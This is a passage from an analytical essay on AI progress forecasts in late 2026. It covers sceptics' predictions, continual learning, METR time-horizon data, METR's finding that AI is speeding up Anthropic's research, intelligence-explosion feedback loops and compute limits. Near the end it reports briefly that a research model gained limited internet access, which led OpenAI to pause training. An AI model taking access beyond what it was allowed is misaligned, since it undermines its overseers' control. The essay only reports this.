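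Marcus's latest argument concerns how much help the models need. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, which AGI would not have required. The guidance matters, and it would probably disqualify the proof as one of the bet's discoveries. But a week before the proof, forecasters had expected one around 2035, according to a post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Marcus once doubted that such models could reason reliably at all, and solving a famous problem unaided is a much higher bar.

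The sceptics' record is mixed:

| Prediction | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deep learning is "hitting a wall" (Marcus, 2022) | Failed |
| No model trained only on text will learn that an object on a table moves when the table does (LeCun, 2022) | Failed by 2023 |
| Longer answers are bound to go wrong (LeCun, 2023) | Failed |
| AI will need more actions than people on ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize) | Failed in September 2026 |
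| LLMs will remain unreliable (Marcus) | Stands so far |
| LLMs will not deliver capable home robots or cars that drive anywhere (LeCun) | Stands so far |
| LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence (Marcus and LeCun) | Unsettled |

Marcus (2026) focuses on money in *The great Generative AI unraveling*. He accepts that reliability may be improving but doubts that it will improve fast enough to justify the investment.

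### Learning on the job

In June 2025, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued on his site (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that a model can solve a hard new puzzle and still be a poor employee if it forgets everything afterwards. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to edit transcripts and choose clips, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors had started with flaws too, but unlike the models, they got better by noticing what worked.

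A model can pick up a user's preferences within a session, but it loses them when the session ends. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. No student would learn that way, however good the instructions became. Summaries carry some information from one session to the next, but they tend to drop the reasons behind decisions. Patel saw a coding agent undo a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reasons for it.

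He gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. He also expected sudden gains once models could learn this way, because copies working in different jobs could pool what they learned.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that the difference is one of degree. People mostly learn on the job by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He added that a little extra training would probably make models good enough at Patel's podcast tasks, and that AI might fully automate AI research before it matched the best human learners. An *AI 2027* co-author similarly argued that once AI could do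 the coding, faster research might produce continual learning within the year.

The ARC-AGI-3 results give some support to both sides. Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only the written notes it chose to save, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Memory made a very large difference, as Patel would expect, but the improvement came from better software, without any change to the trained model. These results can't settle the matter, because a game is much shorter than six months in a job. METR's time horizon can't settle it either, because its human timings resemble those of newcomers to a project.

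Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar case on Patel's podcast in October 2025. He expected a "decade of agents" because agents still lacked continual learning and other abilities and could not use computers well, and he thought AGI was about ten years away. In January 2026 he wrote that his programming had gone from mostly manual to mostly done by agents within weeks. That is a large change, but programming is one of the easiest fields to automate, and other fields could still take a decade. Patel also held to his main point in December 2025. He expected companies to release early forms of continual learning in 2026 but thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

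### Whether people are measuring the wrong thing

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI methods, such as new models, may advance quickly. But developers also have to build products with those methods, and people have to make changes to use the products. In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor call these steps applications and adoption, and they expect the whole process to take decades, as it did with electricity.

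Much of this is about adoption, so it is not evidence that capability will slow. Two of their claims are about capability. First, they argue that benchmarks overstate usefulness, because reliable applications depend on unwritten knowledge that developers gain only through real-world use. Second, they argue that some tasks have a ceiling not far above human performance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. More intelligence helps little when chance decides much of an outcome. This limit would mostly not affect mathematics and programming, where models could keep improving quickly while levelling off elsewhere.

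The philosopher Dan Williams counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics and shares much of their outlook. But in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) argues that even the strongest sceptical arguments cast doubt only on the speed and scale of change, not its direction. He also notes that AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, although superforecasters in 2022 had given it a 2.3% chance of doing so by 2025.

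Some AI ethics scholars reject AGI as a yardstick. In a 2025 paper, "Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research", Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue that the term creates a false impression of consensus and encourages bad science, because researchers cannot properly test progress towards a goal they have not defined. They want specific goals chosen by a wider range of people. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make the related engineering objection that nobody can test whether a system is safe without first stating what it is for.

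This criticism is strong against forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but much weaker against measurements that don't use the concept of AGI, such as METR's time horizon.

In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Patel that it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to declare their own AGI milestones, and proposed 10% economic growth as the real test. Nadella had a stake in how AGI was judged, because OpenAI's contract at the time let it restrict Microsoft's access to new technology after reaching AGI. Growth would also lag behind capability, because it depends on adoption.

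### Earlier signs of a stall

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had long warned that scaling would reach its limits, saw this as confirmation. In 2025 he wrote in a New York Times essay, *How to Rethink A.I.*, that scaling had started to fail. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, thought models could keep improving by using more computing power when they answer questions.

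The reports seem to have been right about pretraining at the time, and OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to a muted reception. But the reports were misleading as a forecast of overall progress. OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model, o1, and in December 2024 it demonstrated o3. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that o3's benchmark results were "well beyond what was anticipated". Pretraining was not finished either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits research on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, though it does not say how much each contributed.

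GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Its name led them to expect a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but o1 and o3 had already delivered much of the improvement, so the final step looked small. According to Daily Planet, Marcus concluded that anyone who thought the current approach was close to AGI was "delusional".

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt calculated that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. Progress had sped up, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours, and he had thought eight hours possible by then. He suspected that o3 had brought a one-time jump and that growth since then was closer to the old rate. GPT-5's release prompted his update, but Redwood Research later clarified that most of the evidence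 came from the rest of the year.

He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years. At that pace, it would have grown from GPT-5's level to 15 to 24 hours by November 2026, depending on which of METR's two GPT-5 estimates one uses. The reported horizon is about 40 hours. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is rough, but progress was clearly faster than he expected.

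Greenblatt also gave a 25% chance that by the start of 2028 AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability, which he calculated would require doublings every 96 days. The latest reported doubling time, 3.6 months or about 110 days, is much closer to that than to his figure of 170 days. But he was also cautious because he thought it would probably take about two more years to get from that milestone to full automation of research engineering, the building and running of experiments, even with AI speeding up the work. Faster doubling would bring the milestone sooner, but it doesn't show that those two years would be any shorter.

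## The evidence on the main points of disagreement

Forecasts differ widely because people disagree about whether gains in coding and mathematics carry over to messier work, whether AI is already speeding up AI research, and whether developers can and will keep using more computing power. Most of the best evidence on the first two points appeared in autumn 2026.

### Do gains carry over to messy work?

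Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls many of the tasks in METR's original suite extremely unrealistic, partly because a program scores all of them. In November, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that rely heavily on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did. Kapoor said these results did not surprise him.

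Both tasks resemble parts of AI research where reinforcement learning is hard to apply, such as deciding what is worth measuring. But a single result can't show whether models are improving. They could have gone from hopeless to nearly useful over the past year and still have produced no useful evaluations at the start or the end of the year.

OpenAI has a trend. On November 18, 2026 it published estimates of how often coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

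| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Success rates ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model for its users. Developers can test that kind of code, so difficulty in checking results is not the only thing holding agents back.

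Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, thinks such data undermine the best-known forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he used ECI scores to estimate METR-style 80% time horizons and compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the ECI-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model on September 1, the ECI-based horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. Naam says the gap is widening.

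The measured growth depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. I fitted METR's success curve to OpenAI's two figures for each month, treating the bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints. The 50% horizon then grows from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough, and the 80% ones are far below the shortest tasks in the data. Still, they suggest that agents became able to finish many more long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

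One reply from Naam's critics is that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of them are, no model can reach 80% success. Removing those tasks would raise October's 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to about 4, still only a tenth of the 40 hours reported for METR's tasks. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap at 80% but probably not the gap at 50%.

The two sets of tasks also differ in that METR's are self-contained, whereas requests from colleagues often rely on unwritten knowledge. That explains part of the gap, but it is also Naam's point, since most jobs consist of such requests. The mix of delegated tasks changes over time. OpenAI reported in September that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, which would make their success rates understate their improvement. But researchers may not delegate work they expect an agent to fail at, which would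 bias the success rates upward.

Two further objections are that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating horizons and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in Naam's comparison. Nobody outside Anthropic can test the second objection, because Anthropic has not published comparable data. A developer could settle the main question by giving successive models the same sample of real tasks, with the impossible ones removed, and reporting whether horizons grow as fast as they do on METR's benchmark.

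### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 times or 3 times.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind this estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

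The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

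Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of unreleased internal models rule out the view that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. He notes that one could still argue for that view using public models alone.

It is harder to say how much of the speed-up AI caused. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025.

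Outsiders can't properly check this because Anthropic redacted evidence, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the disagreement.

Anthropic does not seem to have publicly exaggerated how much AI speeds up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the company's private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

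A small experiment points the same way. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because assignment was random, this is stronger evidence of causation than the Anthropic data. However, the pilot covers only one task, with an easily measured goal, and does not measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

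### Would the speed-up feed on itself?

A doubled pace falls far short of an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and keeps accelerating progress until it reaches superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who studies this possibility, says he now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an explosion would follow. He breaks the feedback loop into three stages.

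1. **Better models supply more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he did, because a moderate rise in ECI seems to have produced a large rise in useful labour. It could weaken if the remaining work needs the kind of judgment that models lacked in METR's November tasks.
2. **More labour produces more total research effort.** Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in compute, which is evidence against the view that compute already limits everything. It could still become the limit later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers could not find them without larger training runs.
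3. **More effort produces better models.** This stage weakens as the easy discoveries run out. Davidson thinks it is slightly stronger than he did, since some recent progress, such as the gains from reinforcement learning, came more easily than expected.

An explosion can happen only if the three stages together are strong enough to keep progress accelerating even with fixed computing power. Davidson thinks this "could go either way". Even if the loop is too weak for an explosion, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

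AI labour also uses computing power that could otherwise go to experiments. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents. Over 250 working days, that would be almost $6 million per researcher.

The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, drew a stronger conclusion from METR's assessment. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times faster. METR's figures imply a similar speed-up if the causes are treated as multiplying, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The estimate would put this speed-up five months ahead of the scenario, although in August the group had judged events overall to be behind schedule.

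All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their methods give these dates for a SAR:

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, meaning skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
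| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI adds to their labour | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These dates are less independent than they appear, because most of the methods rely on recent data from Anthropic. If the total speed-up were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz.

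Even with the settings of its most aggressive forecaster, the group's own model had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. Such a large error is a reason to doubt the model as well as to move the dates. Lifland and colleagues could not work out why the model was wrong, and they warn that they published quickly and may have made errors.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, puts it at about 20%. Even 20% would be high for an event of this kind.

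Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He points to diminishing returns, since keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Developers may therefore need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

Suppose each gain in ability leads to a further gain *r* times as large. An original gain of 1 then produces a total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. In a weak loop with *r* = 0.2, feedback adds only 25% to the original gain. The loop becomes self-sustaining at *r* = 1, where each gain is as large as the last, and above 1 the gains grow.

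Naam wrote this in September, before METR published its assessment, and that assessment gives some reason to raise his estimate of *r*. But a faster pace does not by itself show that *r* has passed 1, because a weak loop can also speed up progress for a while. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. If progress at several developers keeps accelerating through 2027 while compute grows no faster than before, his estimate is probably wrong. If the pace settles at around twice the old rate, an explosion becomes much less likely.

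### Can the inputs keep growing, and will developers let them?

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined how far electricity, chips, data and the delays within very large training runs would limit scaling. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, about as large an increase as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The estimate covers technical feasibility, and such a run would also need funding.

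Revenue has so far grown fast enough to support more spending. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Hardware spending has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to the long-running trend that Genewein and colleagues use. If both trends hold, revenue will cover a growing share of that spending.

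The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is growing faster partly because Anthropic makes up more of it. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so a larger share for Anthropic raises the combined growth rate even if neither company speeds up. Todd is most uncertain whether Anthropic can stay close to tenfold growth once it earns most of the revenue. Investors who share Marcus's doubts about reliability would expect that growth to end, and slower revenue growth would leave less money for compute.

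Developers may also be using up a temporary source of growth. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. While that share is small, a developer can scale up reinforcement learning quickly by moving compute from other uses. Raising the share from 1% to 50% is a 50-fold increase, but after that, moving compute can at most double it, so reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute.

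The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. The essay put the growth of time horizons at about tenfold a year, which is equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months. Its prediction covers another year.

Developers could also choose to slow down. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to pace itself, and OpenAI wrote that rapid recursive self-improvement was not necessarily something to pursue. It said that decision should depend on whether people could keep control and on informed democratic choices. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

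Such a short pause hardly affects the trend. Even if it had stopped all progress, 11 days is only a tenth of a 3.6-month doubling, so the time horizon would end up about 7% shorter than otherwise. A six-month pause across the industry would leave it less than a third as long. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a SAR in 2027 assumes no substantial slowdown of this kind.

Outsiders might find it hard to tell whether a slowdown was real. Companies have more powerful models than the ones they release, so they could delay releases while their research continued at full speed, or slow their research while releasing models they had already built. Figures for total training compute and the abilities of unreleased models over the next two years would show whether the inputs are still growing and whether developers are holding back.
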